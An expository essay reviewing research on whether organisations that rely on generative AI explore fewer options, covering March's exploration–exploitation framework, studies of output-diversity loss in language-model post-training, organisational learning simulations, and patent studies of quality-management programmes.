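# Does Reliance on Generative AI Make Institutions Explore Less?

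## Exploration, exploitation and the worry about typical answers

Every organisation has to divide limited money, staff time and attention between getting better at what it already does and looking for something else to do. The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called these activities *exploitation* and *exploration*, and the names have stuck. Exploration covers search, experimentation, risk taking and play, in which an organisation tries options whose returns are uncertain and distant. Exploitation covers refinement, efficiency and execution, which draw on options whose returns the organisation already knows.

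Many organisations now use generative models to draft plans and suggest ideas. These AI systems produce text, images or designs by sampling from patterns learned in training. Most of the models they use are large language models, which tend to give typical answers. The worry is that an institution that relies on them for options will consider fewer kinds, and so explore less.

Suppose a city wants to cut traffic in its centre. Its transport department has retimed traffic signals for twenty years, owns the software and has engineers who know the junctions, so another round of retiming is exploitation. Charging drivers to enter the centre or moving deliveries to the night would be exploration, because nobody in the department knows how well either would work there. March saw a danger in doing only one or the other. The city would accumulate half-finished pilots without getting good at any of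 them if it only explored, and would settle into a stable arrangement worse than others within its reach if it only exploited.

Later writers have narrowed the meaning of "exploration". Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, searched the abstracts of articles that cite March and found that, of the words he had used for exploration, "innovation" was by far the most common, while "variation", "play" and "experimentation" had become rare. March's wider sense is more useful here because it includes cases such as a city's trial of night deliveries, which are hardly an innovation.

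### Why exploitation crowds out exploration

March's explanation is based on feedback. When the department retimes a junction, delays fall within weeks, its own sensors record the change, and the engineers who did the work get the credit. A congestion charge takes years to design and pass into law, it may fail, and some of its benefits, such as cleaner air, go to people who did not work on it. Returns from exploration are generally less certain, come later, and are further removed from whoever took the action. An organisation that sensibly learns from its results therefore learns to favour exploitation.

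The advantage then compounds, because an organisation gets better at whatever it practises. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described the outcome as a *competency trap*, in which an organisation keeps an inferior routine because practice has made it work better today than a superior one it has hardly tried. As an invented example, suppose that retiming signals could cut delays by at most 10 per cent, and that after twenty years the department achieves 9. A congestion charge could eventually cut them by 20 per cent, but a clumsy first version manages 5. This year's results favour the signals, and another year spent on them does nothing to improve the charge. Levitt and March's own example was software. An office learns which program to use while getting more skilled at the one it has, so comparing programs partly means comparing the office's skill with each.

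Institutions do not always fall into the trap. Levitt and March thought the old routine was unlikely to survive if the new one had much greater potential, and that fast learning within the new routine lowered the risk. The second condition matters for generative AI, because a model that helped the city's engineers design a competent charging scheme in months would make the trap less likely, whatever its effect on the range of ideas they considered.

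In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) described such effects as part of a more general *myopia of learning*, in which learning from experience favours what is near and so overlooks distant times, distant places and failures. The city watches next year's delays more closely than traffic in twenty years' time, and its own centre more closely than the suburbs the cars move into. Its confidence comes from schemes that worked, because people who settle into what they do well experience fewer and fewer failures.

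They also described the opposite, a *failure trap*, in which an organisation abandons each disappointing new idea for another before anyone has practised it enough to make it work. They pointed out that most new ideas are bad and that even good ones perform poorly at first. An institution in this trap might benefit from fewer options. But Levinthal and March judged the drift towards exploitation to be the more common problem, and those who worry about generative models assume they were right.

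### Why a language model gives typical answers

A language model computes how probable each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) is in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next, which produces a *base model*. Given a question about city traffic, a base model assigns the most probability to the phrases and proposals that are most common in writing on the subject. *Typical output* is an answer that a model assigns high probability and therefore produces repeatedly. In a base model, rarer proposals still have a fair amount of the probability.

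Much of that share disappears in *post-training*, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on demonstrations of good answers, and then on human ratings, which push it towards answers that raters score highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced part of the narrowing to the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and computed how probable each answer was under two base models. Raters tended to give the more probable answer a higher score for helpfulness.

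The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* shows what that extra credit does. Write $\pi_{ref}(y)$ for the probability that the base model gives to an answer $y$, $r_{true}(y)$ for the answer's real merit, $\alpha$ for the weight of familiarity in the ratings, and $\beta$ for the strength with which training holds the model close to the base model. The best model by the standard of the ratings is then

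$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{true}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The paired answers gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 for $\alpha$, and any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Equally good answers differ only in the first factor, where a power above 1 widens the gap between their probabilities. If the base model proposes retimed signals 60 per cent of the time and a congestion charge 40 per cent, a $\gamma$ of 5 changes the split to 88 and 12. This can happen even if no rater thought the charge was a worse idea.

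This is an idealised result about one stage of training, and variety disappears at other stages too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Across 15 tasks, the two finished assistants kept 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning. One, trained on demonstrations from just two other models, had lost 62 per cent by the end of the demonstration stage, before any preference training. The other, whose demonstrations came from more sources, had lost 38 per cent by that point and lost a further 23 points in preference training. Raters' taste is therefore only part of the cause, and a narrow set of demonstrations can reduce variety as much. Even a small number of examples can shape a model's output. Hamilton and Mimno, as summarised in *Character-Name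 Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced a stock "Elias/lighthouse" pattern in one open model's fiction to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

The loss of variety on policy questions favors some kinds of answer over others. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked eight families of open models for the best climate solution, before and after post-training, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each. Renewable energy gained most, and the odds of naming it for the larger post-trained models were about 45 times those for the small base models. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, answers shifted toward universal basic income and reskilling and away from landlord and pension reform. The questions were short and included no information about the person asking, so an official who supplied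 a city's traffic counts and budget might well get a different mix of answers. Without such context, though, the results are close to what the worry predicts.

Some of the narrowing is an improvement, because a base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38 per cent of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that models wrote efficient code more often than the human programmers they were compared with, but also wrote glowing reviews of books that had divided human readers. Models do not always narrow, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode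 Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the texts they should match.

The last step is *sampling*. Software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a user can raise a setting called *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities so that rarer tokens come up more often. This makes answers less typical but also lowers their quality. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found that a few tokens have most of the probability. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a random city in the world, for example, it kept answering Valparaíso. The remaining probability is spread over a long tail of sensible and senseless continuations. A higher temperature moves probability into this tail, and much of it goes to the senseless ones. Longer texts are more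 likely to contain nonsense as a result. If each token carried a 1 per cent risk of nonsense, a paragraph of 200 tokens would have only about a 13 per cent chance of containing none. Filters that cut off the tail remove sensible rare tokens along with the senseless ones.

### From typical answers to less exploration

A model that repeats itself does not yet make a city explore less. For that, four links have to hold:

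1. **Model answers cluster.** Many officials ask how to cut traffic, and the model returns much the same few proposals to all of them.
2. **The options of assisted staff cluster.** Their memos resemble one another more than memos they would have written unaided.
3. **The institution chooses from the narrower pool.** The *pool of options* is the whole set of proposals from which the city makes its choice, and nothing else refills it.
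4. **The institution learns less over time.** Schemes that the city never tries teach it nothing, and its practice with signals goes on growing.

Any of these can fail. An engineer who knows the junctions may throw out the model's suggestions and keep only its prose. The council may hold a public consultation or hire consultants, who bring in other schemes (unless they ask the same model). If a department has proposed retimed signals for twenty years, its own pool may have been narrower than the few schemes the model tends to suggest, and then assistance widens it. March gave a reason to worry about the slow loss of learning long before language models existed. He argued that an organisation can improve its official beliefs only by learning from members whose beliefs differ, and in his simulation slower adoption of the official view left everyone knowing more in the end.

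Each kind of evidence bears on only some of the links. Putting one question to a model a thousand times shows whether its answers cluster, but not what a council would do with them. Experiments with AI-assisted writers or inventors show whether their work converges, but usually include no institution to choose among the results. Records of patents or grants show what institutions did, but not which link was responsible.

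### New to whom, and different from what

A typical answer can easily be new to an institution, even though it is almost never new to the world. London and Stockholm have had congestion charges for years, and any language model will mention them, but adopting one would be a major change for a city that has only ever retimed its traffic signals.

The distinction matters because, as Levinthal and March argue, the benefits of a successful experiment spread to everyone, while its costs and risks stay with the organisation that ran it. A single city therefore often does best by copying what worked elsewhere, but if every city does so, no one produces anything to copy. A model that spreads well-known options could in this way raise exploration in each city and lower it across all of them.

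The novelty of one item similarly differs from *collective diversity*, which is how much the items in a pool differ from one another. Five officials might each hand in a memo more novel than anything they would have written alone, and all five might recommend a congestion charge. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* recounts that Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in short stories, where help from a generative model raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Homogenisation* is a fall in collective diversity when many people or organisations use the same or similar models.

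To measure it, researchers mostly use *embedding distance*. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ the distance is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. The diversity of a pool is the average over all pairs, so five memos give ten distances to average.

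Embedding distance can confuse wording with substance. Memos for and against a charge may come out close together because they share most of their vocabulary, while two memos for the same charge, one in legal prose and one built around a shopkeeper's story, may come out far apart. Noise also counts as variety. Peter and colleagues extracted the relevant keywords before measuring, because base models wander off the subject and would otherwise have looked more diverse than they were. Karouzos and colleagues, who note that automatic measures of diversity lag behind human judgement, compared several. On story writing, one Olmo assistant scored 0.80 for variety of wording against the base model's 0.23, but its embedding distance was 0.20 against 0.54. A third measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether texts contradict one another, still found the assistant's stories logically distinct.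 Where a pool holds only a few dozen proposals, as a city's would, someone can read them all and count the separate schemes. A study that does so deserves more trust than one that reports distances alone.

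## Formal models of organisations that learn from a shared source

A generative model can affect the competency trap because it can change how well an institution's routines work, as well as which options the institution considers. Suppose an office's old routine yields 10 a year, while a new one would yield 7 in its first year and 15 once the staff had practised it. If the office chooses by this year's results, it will keep the old routine and be caught in the trap.

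Now the office starts to use a language model. If the model adds 2 to the old routine and 1 to the new one, the office compares 12 with 8. It is better off than before but further from switching, because the gap has grown from 3 to 4. If the model adds 1 to the old routine and 5 to the new one, the office compares 11 with 12. It switches, and practice then improves the new routine further.

In general, let the old routine pay $A$ and the new one $B$ at first, and let the model add $h_A$ and $h_B$ to them. The office switches when

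$$h_B - h_A > A - B.$$

The direction of the effect therefore depends on which routine the model helps more. If it helps the new routine more, the gap narrows, but the office switches only if the difference in help exceeds the original gap of 3. If the model added 1 to the old routine and 3 to the new one, the office would compare 11 with 10 and keep the old routine.

A language model probably helps most with routines that many people have written about. It may help a city little with its own method of retiming signals, which only its engineers know, and hardly at all with a scheme that nobody has tried. It may help a lot with a congestion charge, which has decades of published experience behind it. If so, assistance would push organisations towards routines that are new to them but common elsewhere. The office would also have to keep practising the new routine, which may never reach 15 if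 the model's 5 points replace what the staff would have learned. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills in organisations, recommends checking whether knowledge stays usable after staff leave or the system changes.

In the example, both routines are already known. In a real office, someone has to think of the new one, and that is harder if everyone has learned from the same source.

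### March's organisation and its code

March studied this problem with a computer simulation in his 1991 paper. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Fifty people each start with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). On average, they therefore begin with no knowledge. The organisation also has a *code*, the official beliefs contained in its rules, procedures and training. The code starts with no opinion on any fact.

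Two things happen in every period:

- **People learn from the code.** Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability $p_1$, the rate of socialisation.
- **The code learns from people who know more than it does.** The simulation finds everyone whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code's do, and takes the majority view in that group on each fact. If the majority disagrees with the code, the code changes with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

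If $p_2$ is 0.5, for example, and five of seven well-informed people disagree with the code on some fact, then $k$ is 3 and the code changes with probability 0.875.

Nobody in this organisation observes reality. Knowledge improves only because the code is updated to match people who happen to be right more often, and everyone else copies the code, including its mistakes. Eventually all fifty people hold the same beliefs as the code about every fact, right or wrong, and nothing changes after that.

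March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and measured how much of reality the organisation had right at the end. The best results by far came from a code that learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it. The code soon becomes more accurate than the average person, so each person gains by adopting it quickly. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. If the code is wrong about a fact, people who are right about it may adopt the mistake before the code learns from them. Once they all have, the mistake is permanent. Learning can also be too slow, since people who never learned from the code would gain nothing from their colleagues.

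If a language model takes the place of the code, the danger is that staff adopt its answers too quickly. March also found that individuals have little reason to slow down. He mixed fast learners ($p_1$ of 0.9) with slow ones ($p_1$ of 0.1), and the mixture ended with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average rate. Along the way, the slow learners produced most of the gain, but it went mostly to the fast learners. An engineer who solves a problem without the office's AI assistant could be in the same position, doing the work for a discovery that mainly benefits colleagues.

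Turnover is another source of disagreement. March let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but a few were right where the code was wrong. When people learned quickly from the code, a moderate amount of turnover improved it. Turnover mattered more when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then decayed until it was no better than chance, because an organisation in complete agreement could not correct itself. When each person had a 10 per cent chance of leaving per period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

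Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) extended March's simulation, working from his original program. On a scale where 0 means random beliefs and 1 means perfect knowledge, organisations without turnover reached between 0.7 and 0.82 in a stable world. The best turnover rate in that world was about 1 per cent per period, or one newcomer every two periods in an organisation of fifty. Choosing the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8 per cent in a stable world and 42 per cent in a changing one. When turnover in the stable world exceeded about 3 per cent, March's result reversed, and organisations whose members learned faster from the code ended up knowing more. Fast learning from a shared source therefore reduces knowledge when nothing else renews the variety of beliefs.

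March warned that recruits whose views were already close to the organisation's code of shared beliefs would do much less to renew it than recruits who thought differently. Graduates who learned their trade with the same language model that the office uses might be among those who contribute less.

In Rodan's model, people could also experiment by changing a belief at random. In a changing world, only unrestricted experimentation sustained learning. When people could experiment only on facts the code did not cover, the organisation gained little or nothing. This is discouraging for any office that would restrict experiments to questions its official source cannot answer. If that source is a language model, few such questions remain, because it produces an answer to almost anything.

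Rodan also varied who the code learns from. In March's version, it learns from the best-informed people. Rodan replaced some of them with people chosen for their length of service, and when seniority was the only criterion, the organisation could not learn at all. Language model training differs from March's version here too, because nobody picks the writers and raters with the perfect knowledge of who is right that a simulation allows. But the simulation also leaves out much of the early benefit of a language model, because March's code starts blank and a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge.

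### Adding machines that learn

The people in March's organisation can learn only from one another, through the code. Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, added machine-learning systems to a simulation of this kind. These systems form their own beliefs and contribute them to the organisation's stock of knowledge. The two new settings that matter most are a system's initial learning capability, which depends on how much the organisation invests in setting it up, and how intensively people reconfigure the system afterwards.

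The main finding is that systems with a high initial learning capability reduced the organisation's need for human exploration, which runs against the worry about narrowing. In March's simulation people explore by being slow to adopt the official view, so the finding means an organisation with such systems loses less when its staff conform quickly. The systems do some of the exploring, which also eases the problem that nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

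Human adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but the benefit depended on both the machines and the people. With weak systems, each additional adjustment helped less if people conformed quickly and more if they explored. With strong systems and people who explored, adjustments helped up to a point and then did harm. In a changing world, the organisation still needed human exploration, and it also had to turn the beliefs of its best-informed people into shared knowledge quickly. Strong machine systems were especially useful for that second task, and they helped more as the world became more turbulent.

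Whether this carries over to language models depends on what knowledge they contain. Sturm and colleagues modelled systems that an organisation sets up and adjusts for itself, which can introduce beliefs that its staff lack. A general language model can do the same for an inward-looking department. It adds less to a department whose staff already consult it daily, and even less to the variety of beliefs among departments that all use it.

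Sturm's dissertation, *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023), follows traders at one desk who worked alongside a reinforcement-learning system, which learns from the results of its own choices. For each order, the system used four market variables to choose one of 22 trading algorithms, which the traders had selected from more than 190. It mostly exploited what had worked, while the traders varied their choices more. Sturm concluded that giving the system more trades would risk stagnation if its results were not shared with the traders. From February 2021, the desk showed traders the system's estimates before they traded. Their exploration then became better informed, their trades gave the system more varied experience, and performance improved. Sturm offered the case as evidence in a dispute over whether machine learning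 worsens the myopia of learning, as Balasubramanian and colleagues had argued, or eases it. The evidence covers only one desk over a few months, and the system does not generate text, but its effect on the desk depended on whether people learned from it.

### Copying a leader or choosing from a catalogue

March's model has a single organisation with one code and no rivals. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) instead simulates an industry of 100 firms that learn from one another, with generative AI as the motivating example. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depends on $K$ of the others, where $K$ ranges from 4 to 46 across versions of the model, and a firm's performance is the average value of all 48. Researchers call this an *NK landscape*, where $N$ is the number of decisions.

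Such dependence makes firms get stuck. A shop might profit from opening on Sundays only if it also hired weekend staff and rescheduled its deliveries, and each of these changes alone might lose money. Firms in the simulation improve by changing one decision at a time. When no single change helps, a firm has reached a *local peak* and may learn from others. Almirall and Tucci let it do so in one of four ways:

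| Source | Adopts without testing | Tests the fit first |
|---|---|---|
| One observed firm | Copies part of the best-performing firm it can see | Compares several parts of another firm's set-up and adopts the best |
| Shared catalogue | Adopts a practice from the catalogue | Compares up to ten practices and adopts the best |

The catalogue works like a list of best practices in a trade journal. In each round, the simulation compares the ten best distinct set-ups in the industry. If three of them share the same choices on five decisions, those five choices become an entry. The catalogue can hold up to 100 overlapping entries, none with an estimate of its value. A firm learns a practice's value only by working out how it would perform alongside the firm's other decisions.

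Almirall and Tucci ran a simulation for 400 rounds and measured population diversity as the share of firms with a distinct set-up. The share fell from 0.980 to 0.839 when firms copied the best firm they could see, and from 0.975 to 0.915 when they tested entries from a shared catalogue. It stayed close to the maximum when firms searched alone. Copying draws many firms towards the same few examples, while a catalogue with many entries lets firms with different needs pick different ones. The loss of diversity took time to affect performance. At round 200, the best set-up that any firm had found was about equally good under both methods, but by round 400 firms using the catalogue had found a better one.

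This comparison does not show that the catalogue itself preserved the variety, because the firms using it also tested practices before adopting them, and those practices were bundled differently than in the other firms.

Other runs isolated the value of local judgement, meaning a firm's ability to compare practices in its own circumstances. Being able to compare ten practices instead of one raised the best performance found by 0.0091 in the most diverse industries, but by only 0.0004 in the most uniform. Performance lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best firms ended between about 0.71 and 0.74, so 0.0091 is nearly a third of the difference between the most and least diverse industries. Uniform industries gained little from judgement because their catalogues contained fewer distinct practices to compare. If all ten leaders had the same set-up, the catalogue would contain a single entry.

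Raising the quality of the catalogue did not make up for this. Building it from ten randomly chosen firms instead of the ten best lowered the best performance found by 0.0021, while making the firms nearly identical at the outset lowered it by 0.0268. A firm gains from comparing practices to the extent that some suit it better than others, so improving them all equally does not increase that gain. By this logic, an office that consults a language model would benefit less from five good variants of one scheme than from five different schemes of mixed quality.

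Only the firms with good judgement benefited from it. Firms that could compare ten practices had an average performance of about 0.684, and firms that could not averaged about 0.667, however many capable firms there were. A common rule could not replace this judgement either. When Almirall and Tucci forced every firm that learned from the catalogue to adopt its most widely supported practice, the best performance found fell by 0.0099. Unexpectedly, the firms also became less alike. Two firms differed on an average of 22.6 of the 48 decisions, compared with 18.1 when they chose freely, because each firm repaired the ill-fitting practice in its own way. Diversity can therefore be a sign of poor advice as well as a resource, and measuring diversity alone does not show which it is.

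### A disruption at round 200

Halfway through the simulation, at round 200, Almirall and Tucci also redrew the payoffs of some or all of the 48 decisions, as a new technology or law might change them. The firms kept their existing set-ups.

The change in environment made old knowledge less useful. Before it, firms that chose from the catalogue did better by 0.0210 than firms that made random changes of the same size. After a complete redraw, this advantage fell almost to zero. It became positive again within about five rounds, as the catalogue filled with practices from the new environment, and was close to its former level within twenty. In the new environment, nearly every firm that had been stuck at a local peak could improve with a single change.

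Which effect was larger depended on how diverse the industry was beforehand. The table shows the best performance any firm had found by the end.

| | Least diverse industry | Middle | Most diverse industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 0.7108 | 0.7278 | 0.7402 |
| A quarter of payoffs redrawn | 0.7136 | 0.7249 | 0.7340 |
| All payoffs redrawn | 0.7160 | 0.7242 | 0.7317 |

The least diverse industry gained from the disruption, because it had exhausted its improvements and had little useful knowledge to lose. The most diverse industry lost, because its catalogue had been worth more. It still finished ahead in every row, and even after a complete redraw it did better than the least diverse industry did without one. The common argument that variety protects against shocks is only partly right in this model, because variety raised performance before the shock but also left more to lose.

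These figures are for the best firm, and results for the average firm can differ. When firms were most limited in how many decisions they could change, a complete disruption raised the best performance in the least diverse industry by 0.0025 but lowered the average by 0.0082.

After the change, a practice's popularity was a poor guide to how well it suited a firm. Immediately after a complete redraw, 93.4 per cent of the catalogue's practices were still common among the leading firms, but the differences in how well they suited a given firm had fallen to 58.1 per cent of their earlier level. An office that judged practices by how many others used them would have barely noticed the change. The same caution applies to a language model's typical answers.

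### Is a language model a leader or a catalogue?

Almirall and Tucci call their link to generative AI an analogy. They suggest that many users drawing on one common source resemble firms copying a leader, and that a repertoire with many contributors, which each user judges locally, resembles the catalogue. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates the use of AI directly. Its 100 agents are research teams that each make 20 interdependent decisions. An AI system can advise on 10 of these, such as the choice of data analysis, but not on the rest, such as how to work with patients. A team that consults the AI cannot explore for itself in the same round.

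In the simplest version of the model, the AI gives any team that asks the ten settings of whichever team is currently doing best, regardless of the asking team's other circumstances. This reduced diversity by an average of 25 per cent compared with communities that had no AI. Moderate use of the AI still left teams better off when at least 80 per cent of what determined a decision's value lay within its own half of the problem, because good settings for that half then worked nearly everywhere. When the halves depended more heavily on each other, the advice brought no benefit at best, and frequent use made the final results worse.

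The AI's effect also depended on how many decisions teams could explore by themselves. Teams that could explore only 5 of the 20 kept a small gain from the AI. Teams that could explore 15 gained early but often ended behind comparable teams without AI, because their community had settled too soon on a mediocre solution.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two other designs. One returned the settings of a random team from the top tenth, which helped only when the problem divided cleanly. The other used each team's full set-up to recommend the single change that would improve it most. This personalised advice raised performance across a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it also preserved diversity or slightly increased it, since teams in different situations received different advice. It worked better still when teams focused their own exploration on decisions the AI could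 not advise on. But the design assumes a system that has all the relevant information about a team and can calculate the effect of any change. The researchers note that in practice this would require people to document a great deal that they now leave unstated. A version that sometimes recommended the wrong change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern.

*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) models a human agent and an AI agent working through a sequence of decisions, each basing its next decision on earlier ones. The human gives recent decisions more weight, while the AI weights all the decisions in its memory equally and so amplifies whatever it inherits. The pair did best when the AI followed a human who had started well. When the human had started badly, an agent that ignored the past and chose at random did better than the AI. Sen and Jakkaraju say that real AI systems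 do not update by equal weighting, but the contrast with the other simulations still shows how much a result depends on how its designers model AI.

A language model fits none of these designs exactly. When officials ask one question and take the first answer, the model resembles a leader because everyone hears much the same thing. But the leader in these simulations is the best performer, and a language model's first answer is only the most typical. That answer is closer to the most widely supported practice in the catalogue, and firms that had to adopt that practice did worse than firms that could choose freely. Officials can refuse the answer, so they are more like firms that see one entry at a time. In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, such firms outperformed random movers by 0.0051 on average, compared with 0.0210 for firms that compared ten entries.

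When the official asks for ten different schemes and works out what each would do in this particular city, the model is much more like a catalogue. Its training text comes from many organisations, so it offers variety, though post-training removes some of it. The simulated catalogue is rebuilt every round from the current leaders, but the model's entries may be old, because a model that cannot search for recent material is limited to its training data. When Almirall and Tucci kept some old entries in the catalogue, the average performance of firms that tested practices before adopting them rose by 0.0013 in an unchanged environment and fell by 0.0038 after a complete disruption.

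The evidence so far suggests that the leader better describes ordinary use, while the catalogue better describes careful use. None of these simulations bases its settings on observations of people working with language models. Formal modelling has identified a risk to shared knowledge, but *When AI performs, what remains?* describes that risk as still theoretical.

The simulations of firms and research teams also make testing a practice far easier than it is in reality. Their agents can calculate what a practice would be worth before they adopt it, and it delivers that value from the start. A city cannot calculate the value of a congestion charge in advance, and the first version may perform badly for years. The competency trap depends on that delay, which the two-routine example includes and these simulations leave out. Real organisations face both problems at once, so a city with a varied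 catalogue and good judgement might still reject the best scheme in it after a poor first year.

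## An earlier standardising tool: quality management and patents

Long before language models, companies adopted *process management*, which also made their work more uniform, and their later patents give some idea of how it affected what they invented. A company using it maps the steps by which it buys materials, makes goods or develops products, removes the wasteful ones, and requires staff to follow the rest. Total Quality Management, which became popular in the 1980s in response to Japanese competition, asked every employee to look for improvements. Six Sigma, which started at Motorola, uses statistics to cut defects to about three per million. ISO 9000, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1987, requires a company to write down its processes and follow them, and outside auditors certify that it does.

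Quality management programmes cut costs in factories, and companies then extended them to product development. The management scholars Mary Benner and Michael Tushman suspected that the programmes would do harm there. In *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (2015), they recalled that other researchers had hardly considered this possibility and had blamed disappointing results on late or partial adoption.

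Benner and Tushman expected the harm to come in two ways. Standard procedures reduce the variation that new products depend on. The procedures also influence which projects managers approve, because a manager who has to show measurable improvement will prefer a project that shows results soon, and a product that does not exist yet has no baseline to improve on. Either effect could lead a firm into the competency trap.

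### Patents in paint and photography

To test the idea, Benner and Tushman (*Process Management and Technological Innovation*, 2002) tracked the ISO 9000 certificates and patents of paint and photography firms from 1980 to 1999. Benner explained the choice of industries to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where she taught. Photography was moving from film to digital technology, so its firms potentially needed new ideas, while paint makers mostly wanted to cut costs and use less solvent.

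A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. Benner and Tushman sorted each firm's patents by how much of this earlier knowledge the firm had already used in its own patenting. Suppose a photographic film company's new patent cites ten earlier ones. If the company had drawn on eight of them before, the new patent is 80 per cent familiar and counts as exploitation. If it had drawn on none, the patent counts as exploration because the knowledge is new to the company, even if every electronics company had been using it for years.

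In both industries, more certification went with more patents that reused the firm's own knowledge, and these made up a larger share of the total. In photography, the number of patents based entirely on new knowledge also fell significantly, though the effect in paint was weaker. This fall is evidence that exploitation displaced exploration. The larger share alone would not show that, because a firm could add patents that reuse its knowledge while keeping all its exploratory work.

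The decline in photography also reached patents that were partly familiar. Patents that drew on the firm's existing knowledge for less than 40 per cent of their content gave way to those that drew on it for 80 per cent or more. A film manufacturer's patent that combined the firm's own coating chemistry with unfamiliar electronics could have been in the declining group, even though it used what the firm already did well.

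Firms chose when to seek certificates, so the patents do not prove that certification caused the change. Managers who had decided to get the most out of film might have bought an efficiency programme and cut exploratory research for the same reason. Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities* (2009), notes that ISO 9000 spread in the 1990s just as digital technology was increasingly replacing film. This partly strengthens the result, because firms with an ageing technology had good reason to explore more. But a firm might also have turned to efficiency because it expected its revenue to fall. Benner and Tushman speculated that similar inertia might explain why Kodak and Polaroid responded slowly to digital cameras.

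The competency trap also requires that the neglected option was better, which patent counts cannot show. In photography, the later decline of film leaves little doubt that it was, but a paint company that spent those twenty years refining its existing products may have lost nothing.

### Depth and scope in robotics

Benner and Tushman placed each patent on a single scale from new to familiar, as March had placed exploration and exploitation at opposite ends of one line. Katila and Ahuja (2002), in *Something Old, Something New*, argued that a firm's search has two dimensions. *Depth* is how often the firm reuses what it knows, and *scope* is how much of what it uses is new to it. They measured both from the citations in a firm's patents for a given year, compared with the previous five years:

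$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{earlier uses of this year's citations}}{\text{all citations this year}}, \qquad \text{scope} = \frac{\text{citations new to the firm}}{\text{all citations this year}}.$$

In their example, a firm has ten patents with ten citations each. Eighty of the hundred citations are new to the firm, so its scope is 0.8. The firm has used ten of the other twenty twice before and ten three times, which makes fifty earlier uses across a hundred citations, or a depth of 0.5. Another firm with the same scope would have a depth of 2 if it had used each of its twenty familiar citations ten times before.

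The sample consisted of 124 makers of industrial robots, 78 of them Japanese, 27 American and 19 European. Katila and Ahuja related each firm's depth and scope to the number of new robots it introduced a year later. They counted 1,898 new robots between 1985 and 1996, and controlled for research spending, profitability, nationality and collaboration with other firms.

Greater depth went with more new robots up to a point, and then with fewer. This fits the idea that a firm first gets better at using what it knows, and later runs into the limits of its technology and becomes rigid. Katila and Ahuja had expected too much scope to hurt as well, because unfamiliar knowledge is hard to integrate, but more scope went with more robots throughout. They suspected that few firms had searched widely enough for it to do harm. For a firm with average depth and scope, a 10 per cent increase in depth went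 with 10.1 per cent more new robots, and a 10 per cent increase in scope with 11.3 per cent more.

Depth and scope also reinforced each other. They were almost uncorrelated (−0.003), even though the formulas push them in opposite directions to some extent, since a firm whose citations are all new must have a depth of zero. So among robot makers, knowing old technology well did not generally come at the expense of learning new technology.

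The study counted a robot as new if any of its design characteristics differed from those of the firm's earlier products, so a slightly stronger arm and an entirely new type of machine each added one to the total. Firms that combined depth with scope introduced more new robots, but the count does not show whether those robots were more unusual.

### Does more exploration pay?

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, looked at what investors thought of the balance between exploration and exploitation. They followed 279 manufacturers in the 1989 S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through 2004. A program searched 258,513 Reuters news items about these companies for the words March had used to define the two activities. Words such as "search", "risk" and "discovery" counted as exploration, and "production", "efficiency" and "execution"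 as exploitation. A company's score for a year was the share of these words that counted as exploration.

The measure of performance was *Tobin's Q*, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Investors pay for the profits they expect, so Tobin's Q can reflect the returns of exploration before they arrive. As the exploratory share increased, Tobin's Q rose and then fell. About 80 per cent of the companies had exploratory shares below the peak, which fits March's view that organisations drift towards exploitation.

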